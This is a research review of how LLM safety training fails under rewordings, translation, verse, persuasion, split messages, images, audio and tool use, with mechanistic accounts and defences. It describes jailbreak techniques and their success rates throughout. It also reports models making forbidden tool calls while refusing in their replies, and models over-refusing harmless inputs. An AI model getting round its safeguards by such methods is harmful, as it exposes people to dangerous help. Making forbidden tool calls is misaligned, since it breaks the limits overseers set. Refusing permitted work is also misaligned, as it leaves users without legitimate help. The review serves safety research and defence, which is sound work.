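Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Each model answered each prompt once, with randomness set to the minimum.

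| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Only the Chinese translation clearly raised a success rate, and only on GPT-4o mini. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four rewordings succeeded less often than the original. Yet for 13% of the requests, that model answered the original safely and at least one rewording harmfully. The average success rates did not show this because the rewordings worked on different requests.

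Part of this might be luck, because testing five forms of a request also means five tries. To check, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and no verdict changed. They did not run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the effect was largest. They also reworded 250 harmless prompts, and between 6% and 18% of those switched from an answer to a refusal under at least one rewording. Rewording therefore changed responses in both directions, which looks more like general instability than a weakness attackers could reliably exploit.

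Zhou and colleagues contrast their small translation effects with an earlier attack that succeeded about 79% of the time on GPT-4, and they attribute the difference partly to better safety training. But the earlier attack used languages that are rare in training data, and Chinese is not rare. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports broader, human-checked testing, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

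Changing a request's tone also makes little difference once the number of attempts is taken into account. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening, and tried them on 16 models, mostly open-weight ones. On 200 requests from HarmBench, the neutral wording succeeded 10% of the time on average and the tonal rewrites 36%. The 36% appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked, because no single tone averaged more than 14%. Only curiosity, fear and compassion did better than the neutral wording, and only slightly, while the other eight tones did worse.

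Verse had a far larger effect. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into poems and gave each of 25 models one try at every prompt in both forms. Across all the models, success rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. The average conceals a wide spread:

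| Model | Prose | Verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

"Universal" is too strong a word for the attack, which worked very well on some companies' models and poorly on others. On Claude Haiku 4.5, poems worked less well than prose. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the request in a poem. If that explains the Haiku result, it isn't evidence that the model's safety training held.

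The exact rates may also be off, because the three judges were among the 25 models and their rubric counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even without usable details. But the judges agreed well with human labels on 600 answers, and judging errors seem unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 67%.

Like the past tense, verse keeps the request roughly the same but makes it look like a different kind of text. The poems used metaphor and imagery, so a model had to interpret them before it could find the request. It makes sense that Gemini 2.5 Pro had so much more trouble with poems than with Zhou and colleagues' four rewordings, none of which worked better on it than the original request.

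Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results on more recent ones for persuasive rewriting, a well-known attack in which the prompt argues for an answer. Each attempt was a single message, with no feedback from earlier failures. The attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These rates are low, but the newest model, Fable 5.1, had the highest, so a company's progress against a known attack does not necessarily carry over to its next release. The rates would also rise with repeated attempts. If an attacker made twenty independent attempts per request, at least one would succeed for at most about 8% of requests on Fable 5 and at most about 80% on Fable 5.1.

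An attack in that study counted as a success only if at least four of five judges voted that it was, which is a demanding standard. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the method of judging can matter for persuasion. On their three small models, the same persuasive attack succeeded 52.7% of the time according to a language model with a written rubric, but 6.7% according to a trained classifier.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tested past-tense requests on small open-weight reasoning models whose added safety training contained only plain harmful requests. The training substantially reduced the attack's success rate, but the rate remained high. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) found that past-tense requests still worked on recent image generators and again did better than future-tense ones, but the paper's success rates are too inconsistent to rely on. Neither test covers the large companies'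 current chat models. If those models now refuse past-tense requests, that may only be because their developers trained them on the examples that Andriushchenko and Flammarion published in 2024.

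## What happens when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form?

The same request can reach a model in different forms. Someone could type the stop sign question in one message, spread it over several, or put part of it in an image. Broomfield and colleagues found that such changes often determined whether an attack worked on models from 2023 and 2024, sometimes helping the attack and sometimes hindering it. Tests on newer models give mixed results for images. The results for tools are more consistent, and models that can use them usually refuse less.

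### One message or several

Most multi-turn attacks (those spread over several messages) have no single-message version with the same meaning to compare against, because the attacker writes each message in response to the model's last answer. Broomfield and colleagues instead wrote each attack as one message, then split it into pieces and sent them one at a time. Both versions contain practically the same text in the same order, so a consistent difference in results must come from splitting the text, including the replies the model gives between pieces.

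They also needed attacks that sometimes worked, and undisguised requests almost never did in early trials, so they replaced the revealing words with code words and told the model what each one meant. The results therefore show how division affects coded requests and might not apply to plain ones.

The main figures come from *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues tested eight models and labelled 382 observations by hand. Requests sent in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time, and those divided across several messages succeeded 24.1% of the time, so dividing a request appears to make little difference.

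But similar averages can hide successes on different requests, as happened with the rewordings that Zhou and colleagues tested. Gibbs and colleagues therefore calculated

asymmetry = attacks that worked in only one form / attacks that worked in at least one form

Half of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked in only one format. 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed the first group. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a third of successful attacks working only in a single message and none working only over several. Averaging over models partly cancels these differences.

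Luck can also produce asymmetry, because each prompt ran only once in each form. If every attack had an independent 20% chance of success in either form, about 89% of the successful ones would work in only one form, even though the form made no difference. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore better evidence that form matters than its size is. For Claude 3 Opus, even the direction may rest on few cases. Its 41.7% and 8.3% are 5/12 and 1/12, so the sample could have contained as few as 12 successful attacks, with six that worked in only one form, split five to one. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but seem right to doubt that luck explains everything, because several models leaned clearly one way.

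### Words in images

The image experiments were larger, with 500 harmful instructions, six models and three runs of each main attack. Broomfield and colleagues moved the harmful phrase from the text into either one image or several images that each held a fragment of it. The average success rate was 16.4% with one image and 28.4% with several.

These averages seem to cover slightly different attacks. They match the paper's detailed results only if a variant with a colour code is included in the figure for several images but not in the one for a single image. The averages are about 17% and 28% with the variant in both, and about 16% and 25% with it in neither, so the gap remains in both cases.

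The simplest image attacks, with no code and no coloured backgrounds, show how much the models differed:

| Model | Text only | One image | Several images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

On Gemini 1.5 Flash, one image worked more than twice as often as several, although its rates over all the image variants were closer, at 47.3% and 42.3%. The other five models averaged about 10% with one image and 23% with several. Including Gemini 1.5 Flash narrows the gap, with averages of about 20% and 24%.

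The text column is a less exact comparison because the image versions also included instructions for putting the words together and a request for detailed steps. Those additions could explain some of the rise from text to images.

### When the model can't follow the input

GPT-3.5 probably did better against divided messages because it couldn't follow them. It understood only 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the divided ones, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that models understood, success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for divided ones, a gap of seven percentage points instead of the three found across all attacks. When a model understood both versions, nearly all the difference in results came from attacks that worked only when divided. Dividing a message apparently made models less likely to understand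 it, but also less likely to refuse it when they did.

The same problem affects the translated images. Image attacks in Welsh and Tamil succeeded 8.58% of the time, against 22.35% in English, but this gap is weak evidence of resistance because the models understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images. A single Welsh image succeeded against GPT-4o 86% of the time, yet in a separate check GPT-4o understood 3.6% of such inputs. A model normally has to understand a request to give a harmful answer, so at least one of those two figures is probably wrong.

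A model can also refuse an unusual form without recognising any harm in it. Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless instructions into two of their image forms, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the resulting inputs, including one about how road crews replace a stop sign. It also had the lowest attack success rate on the harmful equivalents, at 13%. GPT-4o refused only 13% of the harmless inputs but had a 44% attack success rate. Across the six models, more false refusals tended to go with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.70), but six models are too few to rule out chance. A general tendency to refuse odd-looking inputs may therefore explain much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low attack success rate.

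### Rewriting the request first

If a model refuses a request in plain English and answers it in another form, one remedy is to translate the request back. Broomfield and colleagues built a guard that does this in four steps:

1. A model restates the whole input, including any images, as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the restatement.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives the refusal.
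4. If not, the main model answers the original input, and the user receives that answer.

The guard depends on safety training having covered plain English well. It would turn a Welsh version of the stop sign question into the English one, and a model that refuses the question in English would then refuse the Welsh version.

Broomfield and colleagues tested the guard against the two image attacks that had worked best on GPT-4o, using GPT-4o for both the restating and the answering. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while false refusals rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia, cut the success rate to 7% but falsely refused 42% of harmless inputs. The guard did well for such a simple method, but the same automated evaluator detected refusals inside it and scored the final answers, so the evaluator's mistakes could have affected both.

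The guard can't catch a request that the model would answer in plain English anyway, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10% of the text-only requests. It also fails if the restatement leaves out the harmful part, because step 4 then sends the original input to the main model with no further protection. The researchers therefore recommend a restating model at least as capable as the main one. A faithful restatement may also preserve whatever made an attack work, such as a persuasive argument or a false claim of authority.

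Long conversations are another gap, since the tested version did not use earlier messages. Nothing in the guard is specific to the two image attacks, so it might well work on other forms, but the experiment didn't test that. The extra steps also make every harmless request slower and more expensive.

### Newer tests of conversations, images and audio

More recent comparisons of long conversations are usually less exact. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single messages with conversations that have the same harmful aims. Extending the conversation to six turns raised success by up to 44.8%. But the conversations differed from the single messages in wording as well as length, and this figure comes from the five categories of harm in which single messages had been least successful. Almost any other attack would probably look better than single messages in categories chosen that way.

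An attacker may also have more chances to adjust their approach over a conversation, so *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares multi-turn attacks under the same resource limits.

The success of image-based jailbreaks depends on what the tester puts in the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports tests on three open-weight models, from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, in which the entire harmful instruction was moved into an image. The success rate rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and it rose in 126 of 156 comparisons. The rise was larger, at 11.6 points, when the original prompt contained only text.

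*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found almost no difference in the other kind of case, where an image that is harmless by itself accompanies a text. Over eight models, success was 35% for text alone and 31% with images. The individual models again varied in both directions:

| Model | Text only | Text with image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
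| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% |

The two newest commercial models in the table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had nearly the same average result in both forms. That is encouraging, but different requests could still have succeeded in each form, as happened with single and divided messages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) even reports that attacks succeeded more often when the harm was explicit in the text (47%) than when it was mainly in the image (32%). The models may have missed some of the harmful meaning in the images.

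There is less evidence about audio. In one example from *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a small model refused a harmful request written as text, answered safely when part of the request was in an image, and gave harmful instructions when the request combined image, speech and text. *Omni-SafetyBench* also warns that models sometimes look safe only because they can't understand a combined input. *MUSE* (2026) describes a platform that can switch between text, images, audio and video during a conversation while keeping the same aim, which should make matched tests easier to run.

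### Models that can use tools

A tool is a program that a model can call, for instance to zoom in on an image or look up a record. Researchers can give a model tools without changing the user's request, which allows a fairly clean comparison of the model with and without them.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, sent the same harmful requests, each consisting of text and an image, to 11 models with and without four image-related tools. The models failed to refuse more often with tools on all three benchmarks. The average rise was 5.7 percentage points, and these are some of the individual results:

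| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The effect was small on GPT-5.4 and not drastic on any of these models, but it went in the same direction every time, unlike the effects of images or divided messages. Different prompt formats hardly changed the result on the five commercial models. Google's own image-agent version of Gemini 3 Flash showed a larger rise, from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the effect isn't limited to the researchers' setup.

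The content of the tool results seems to matter little. Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, and the failure rate stayed at about 34%. They suspect that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, which fits that explanation, though a reminder might help for other reasons. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that was going to refuse anyway would probably make fewer calls.

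Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, trace the problem to an earlier point, the descriptions of the tools. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 58% in an ordinary chat to 3% with the instructions and tool descriptions of an agent (a model set up to act through tools). They then measured how well a signal inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

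| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 |
| Chat lengthened with harmless text | 0.916 |
| Agent with tool descriptions in the usual structured format | 0.740 |
| Same descriptions as plain text | 0.885 |
| Structured format with meaningless words | 0.776 |

The format therefore did more damage than the length or the content. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the fake zoom result, since both zoom tools needed a description. However, nobody has shown that the format has the same effect on the large commercial models.

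Tools also let a model do something harmful without writing anything harmful. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for cases in which a model made a forbidden tool call, such as retrieving private records, and then refused in its final reply. All six models they tested sometimes did this, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, there were 219 such cases, roughly 5% of the attack runs under that prompt. The refusals still kept the private data out of the reply, but a test that checked only the reply would have recorded a safe result.

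Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked how often a refusal in chat carries over to a matched request with tools. Their measure is

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

They tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests each.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
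| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3's refusals failed to carry over to the versions with tools more than twice as often as Llama's. The two versions of each request match less closely here than in the tests by Takehi and colleagues, because only the versions with tools named particular tools. That difference in wording may explain some of the difference in refusals between the two forms.

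Command R 7B looks the safest partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity by not counting a reply as a refusal if the model only says that it lacks the right tool.

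An attack can be less effective when it arrives through a tool. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026), an attack succeeded on 58% of requests to GPT-4o when it came directly from the user, but on 20% when it arrived in a simulated tool result. The rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 52% to 26%. A model may be more cautious with text from a tool than with a user's message, or may just be less likely to follow instructions in tool text.

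Pan and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeKeep, that resembles the rewriting guard. It judges each request with the tool descriptions in plain text, then passes on only the requests that seem safe, with the original descriptions. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, though the models still failed to refuse almost three in ten. A version that made the same check with the structured descriptions did less well, so the change to plain text contributed to the improvement.

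## Why can a model resist rewordings and still fail on a new kind of attack?

A model that refuses ten wordings of the stop sign question may have learned to recognise requests for help with vandalism, or it may only react to features that the ten wordings share. Testers can't find out which from rewordings alone and have to ask the question in a form that lacks those features. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what safety training fails to teach, and since 2024 some have examined the models' internal workings to find out.

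### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues gave the two best-known explanations in 2023.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that sets these objectives against each other. For example, the prompt might add harmless-looking rules about the reply's wording that no ordinary refusal could satisfy. Instruction training pushes the model to follow the rules. Once the reply starts by agreeing, pretraining also pushes the model to continue, because text rarely switches from agreement to refusal mid-paragraph.

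Mismatched generalisation is a gap in coverage between pretraining and safety training. A model may have seen enough of an encoding on the internet to follow instructions written in it, even though its safety training included no refusals in that encoding. The model then answers an encoded request as it would any other instruction, and the prompt doesn't need to contain anything that conflicts with safety training.

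Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 30 attacks built mostly from the two principles. For each of 32 harmful prompts drawn from the companies' own red teaming, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 new prompts that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked directly. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these prompts for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The best single attack on each model worked on 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

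The attacks' high success rates don't establish that they worked for the proposed reasons. Small changes to the attacks provide better evidence. Instructions about how the reply should open succeeded on 22% of the 32 prompts to GPT-4, but on 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded ordinary refusals succeeded on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed them. The altered prompts looked about as odd as the originals, so oddness alone can't explain the results.

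The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less clear, because Wei and colleagues' main example of it seems to depend on competing objectives too. Their Base64 attack worked on 34% of prompts to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude when both the request and the reply were encoded, but on 9% and 0% when only the request was. The encoded reply therefore contributed a lot, and they compare its effect to that of a prescribed opening, which is one of their examples of competing objectives.

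They could also confirm their account only indirectly, since neither company had published its training data.

### Would a larger model do better?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither the conflict between training objectives nor mismatched generalisation. The conflict would remain in a bigger model because training typically rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained version even while it learns to refuse. Scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, because a more capable model can read more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the encoded prompts and failed on a harmless one too, so the encoding attack became a threat only with GPT-4. Some attacks worked less well on GPT-4, including a role-play prompt that succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4.

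GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in much more than size. A closer comparison comes from Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had no safety training yet, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and trained both on the same 5,000 harmful requests with plain refusals and 30,000 helpful examples. Then they measured how often several known attacks worked:

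| Attack | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct harmful requests) | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 45.5% | 70.0% |
| Self Cipher, from research on ciphers | 58.0% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Both models refused nearly all the direct requests but far fewer of the attacks. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on the two attacks with the most elaborate prompts and better on the two that mainly rephrase the request. Perhaps a more capable model is better both at following a complicated attack and at noticing harm in a reworded request. But the researchers trained all the weights of the small model and only a small set of added weights in the large one, so size was not the only difference.

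More refusal training didn't reliably help either. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 800 to 5,000, past-tense attacks succeeded less often on both models, but the success rate of the collected jailbreaks rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on the small model and from 55% to 70% on the large one. The larger dataset also had twelve times as many helpful examples, so harmful requests fell from about 24% of the dataset to 14%. The added helpful examples may have outweighed the added refusals, which would be a case of competing objectives.

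What the safety training covers seems to matter more than the model's size. The same paper tested Llama 3 8B with Meta's own safety training. This model is slightly older than the one that failed so badly above and has the same number of weights, but the collected jailbreaks succeeded on only 2% of requests and Self Cipher on none. Past-tense requests still worked 21% of the time and persuasion 32%. Meta may have trained the model on similar attacks, in which case the result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of.

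*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 attacks, some from Wei and colleagues, on five small open-weight models and found similarly uneven success rates. The median attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 4% of the time, but the best one reached 40%. On Mistral's 8B model, the median was 26% and the best exceeded 90%.

The evidence for the largest current models is only indirect. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced attackers working against deployed safeguards, and 19 of them use ciphers. Experts evidently still find ciphers worth using three years after Wei and colleagues pointed to them. Even so, in the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* reports, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven attack families, at 9.4%. No large developer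 now relies on scale alone, so a current model that resists ciphers is not a counterexample to the 2023 claim about scale.

### What safety training changes inside a model

If safety training misses some inputs, the weights should contain a trace of this. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for one in small models trained on an artificial language, where they controlled all the data.

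Each input in that language combined a task with something to perform it on, and only the combination could be harmful. In English, "cut down a dead tree" and "the history of a stop sign" are harmless, but "cut down a stop sign" is a request for help with vandalism. The researchers trained models to carry out tasks, then used three methods of safety training to make them output a fixed refusal symbol for harmful combinations.

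They compared the weights of certain layers before and after. If W is a layer's weights before safety training, ΔW is the change, and a is the set of activations that reaches the layer, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For harmless inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer's output barely changed. For harmful inputs, ΔWa was larger and pointed mostly in directions that W alone could hardly produce. Safety training had in effect added a small detector for harmful inputs, whose signal later layers can turn into a refusal.

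Jain and colleagues then checked whether the marked inputs formed a separate group. For each input x they calculated

τ(x) = distance from the average harmful input − distance from the average harmless input

where the distances are between activations. A positive τ puts x nearer the harmless group and a negative τ nearer the harmful one. The two groups separated clearly, especially in the deeper layers, and stronger methods of safety training pushed them further apart. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed similar separation. The researchers also added more of ΔW than training had, which made the weakest of their three methods more resistant to jailbreaks without harming performance on safe inputs. That is good evidence that ΔW produces the refusals and doesn't merely accompany them.

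One of their measurements bears directly on rewordings. After safety training, a model's output became less sensitive to small changes in harmful inputs, and more sensitive to small changes in harmless ones. Once the detector has marked an input as harmful, a slight alteration usually leaves it marked. (These were small changes in the numbers that represent the input, so the parallel with changing a few words is loose.)

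To imitate mismatched generalisation, Jain and colleagues used task symbols that they had left out of safety training but that meant the same as symbols they had included, as a Welsh verb might mean the same as an English one. To imitate competing objectives, they mixed harmful and harmless instructions in one input. With one training method, the weakest of these attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. Stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of harmless inputs, and the strongest barely triggered ΔW.

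Because the analysis included only successful attacks, the resemblance could be a result of an attack's success and not its cause. A model is bound to process any input it accepts somewhat like the other inputs it accepts. But this selection doesn't easily explain why successful examples of strong attacks looked more harmless than successful examples of weak ones, since the model accepted both. A bigger problem is that a toy language may not capture what happens in a chat model. The Llama experiments give stronger support to the account of how safety training works than to the account of how jailbreaks get around it.

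### Learning a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the missed inputs to how developers teach refusal. The training data pairs thousands of harmful requests with nearly the same short apology. These examples are very easy to learn from, because a model can get them right by reacting to surface features the requests share, such as certain words or a blunt "how do I" question. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Once the shortcut works, training does not push the model to use the much richer understanding of harm it gained in pretraining.

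To find out whether the unused knowledge was there, they let the trained models answer each attack many times. Extra attempts usually favour the attacker, but here they favoured the model, as the attack failed if any of the answers was safe. On the smaller model, trained on the larger dataset, the attacks' success rates fell as follows:

| Attack | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
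| Collected jailbreaks | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge to handle these attacks and that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently.

The measure is too lenient to prove this. A model that gave a safe answer only 5% of the time, independently on each try, would give at least one safe answer in 64 tries about 96% of the time. Some of those answers might also be safe only because they were confused. The paper doesn't report the natural control, which would be to put harmless requests in the same forms and sample 64 answers to each. If the model refused those just as often, its occasional refusals of harmful requests would reflect randomness rather than knowledge. The paper's other main result is that training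 models to reason about safety before answering made them much more resistant, which better supports the idea that the knowledge was already there.

The researchers also use a standard inequality from work on how models carry over to new data, which says roughly

error on new attacks ≤ error on familiar requests + distance between the two + a remainder

The distance is between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of input. The error on familiar requests was tiny, so the distance was the quantity to examine. The attacks lay far from direct harmful requests and were mixed in with helpful ones, which agrees with what Jain and colleagues saw. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, so many errors are possible when the distance is large, but not certain.

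### Recognising harm without refusing

Later work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. The mechanistic study and the shortcut account are therefore only partly right in suggesting that a successful attack makes a harmful request look harmless to the model.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activations of three small open-weight models at the last word of the user's request and at the markers between the request and the reply. Activations at the last word clustered mainly by whether the input was harmful, while those at the markers clustered mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

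Correlations like these can mislead, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was no, but the models began to answer yes when the researchers added the harm signal. Adding the refusal signal generally left the answer at no. The harm signal therefore seems to affect how the model judges a request, while the refusal signal mostly affects whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

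This undermines an inference made in several earlier studies. They found that jailbreaks resemble harmless requests at the end of the input, and inferred that the model had failed to recognize the jailbreaks as harmful. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two may look alike there because the model is about to answer both. The objection probably applies in part to Jain and colleagues' results too, since they measured activations from the end of the input onwards.

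The same separation appears in over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues collected harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, such as those that used an alarming word in an innocent sense. A simple detector based on the harm signal in the models' activations correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of them as harmless, depending on the model. This is what one would expect if refusal had become tied to surface cues.

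### Do different attacks work the same way inside?

Different jailbreaks may exploit different internal weaknesses, so repairing one may leave the others open. If all jailbreaks exploited the same weakness, a developer who repaired it could also gain protection against attacks that nobody had invented yet.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism is in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). For each type of attack, they took the average difference in activations between harmful requests with the attack and the same requests without it. They then subtracted that difference from the model's activations as it processed other types of attack that had previously succeeded. On four older open-weight models, this reduced the success rate from 100% to at most about 14% on average, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57%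 and 71%. The effect even transferred between attacks based on competing objectives and those based on mismatched generalisation, although they left out the Base64 attacks and tested milder examples, such as requests in Italian.

It isn't clear how much this shows about the attacks themselves. Each difference runs from a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, to a disguised one, which it answers. Subtracting it therefore pushes the model back towards refusal however the attack worked, so subtracting the same difference could stop two attacks that work in different ways.

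Kirch and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different test. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% to 80% accurate on the types of attack they had trained on. When the researchers left one of the ten most successful attacks out of training and tested on it, average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing. The only exception was the Mistral model, which had little safety training. The features associated with success on nine attacks therefore predicted success poorly on the tenth.

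More recent work shows what some of the different routes look like. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in two small models for successful attacks of three kinds:

| Kind of attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopting a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present |
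| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The model thus still marks the request as harmful in persona attacks, while code attacks resemble harmless requests on both counts. The evidence for each kind comes from a single published attack, so other persona or code attacks might behave differently. The middle row is also puzzling because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. This doesn't fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the signal, and perhaps the signal is less decisive than it appears.

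Chua and colleagues also looked at the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the replies. The harm signal returned strongly for personas and rewritten requests, and weakly for code. By then the model had started to comply, so the signal came too late. This fits the earlier observation about prescribed openings, that pretraining makes a model likely to finish a reply once it has begun.

Role-play is the kind of attack that researchers have traced most carefully. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form, as a question about cutting down a stop sign might go with one about replacing it. They put both in the same role-play, so that any difference between them had to come from the request. Their measure was

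retention = (d · r) / (r · r)

where r is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and d is the same difference with it. A value near 1 means that the distinction has survived at full strength, and a value near 0 that it has mostly gone. In successful attacks the distinction stayed strong at the request itself and weakened where the reply begins. Reversing some of the changes that role-play had caused made the models refuse again, so those changes probably helped to cause the failure.

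Chowdhury and colleagues also added and removed parts of the role-play, such as the persona and the scenario. A part that did little by itself could matter a lot alongside the others. This resembles the problem with combined attacks, where tests of the parts may not predict the result for the whole.

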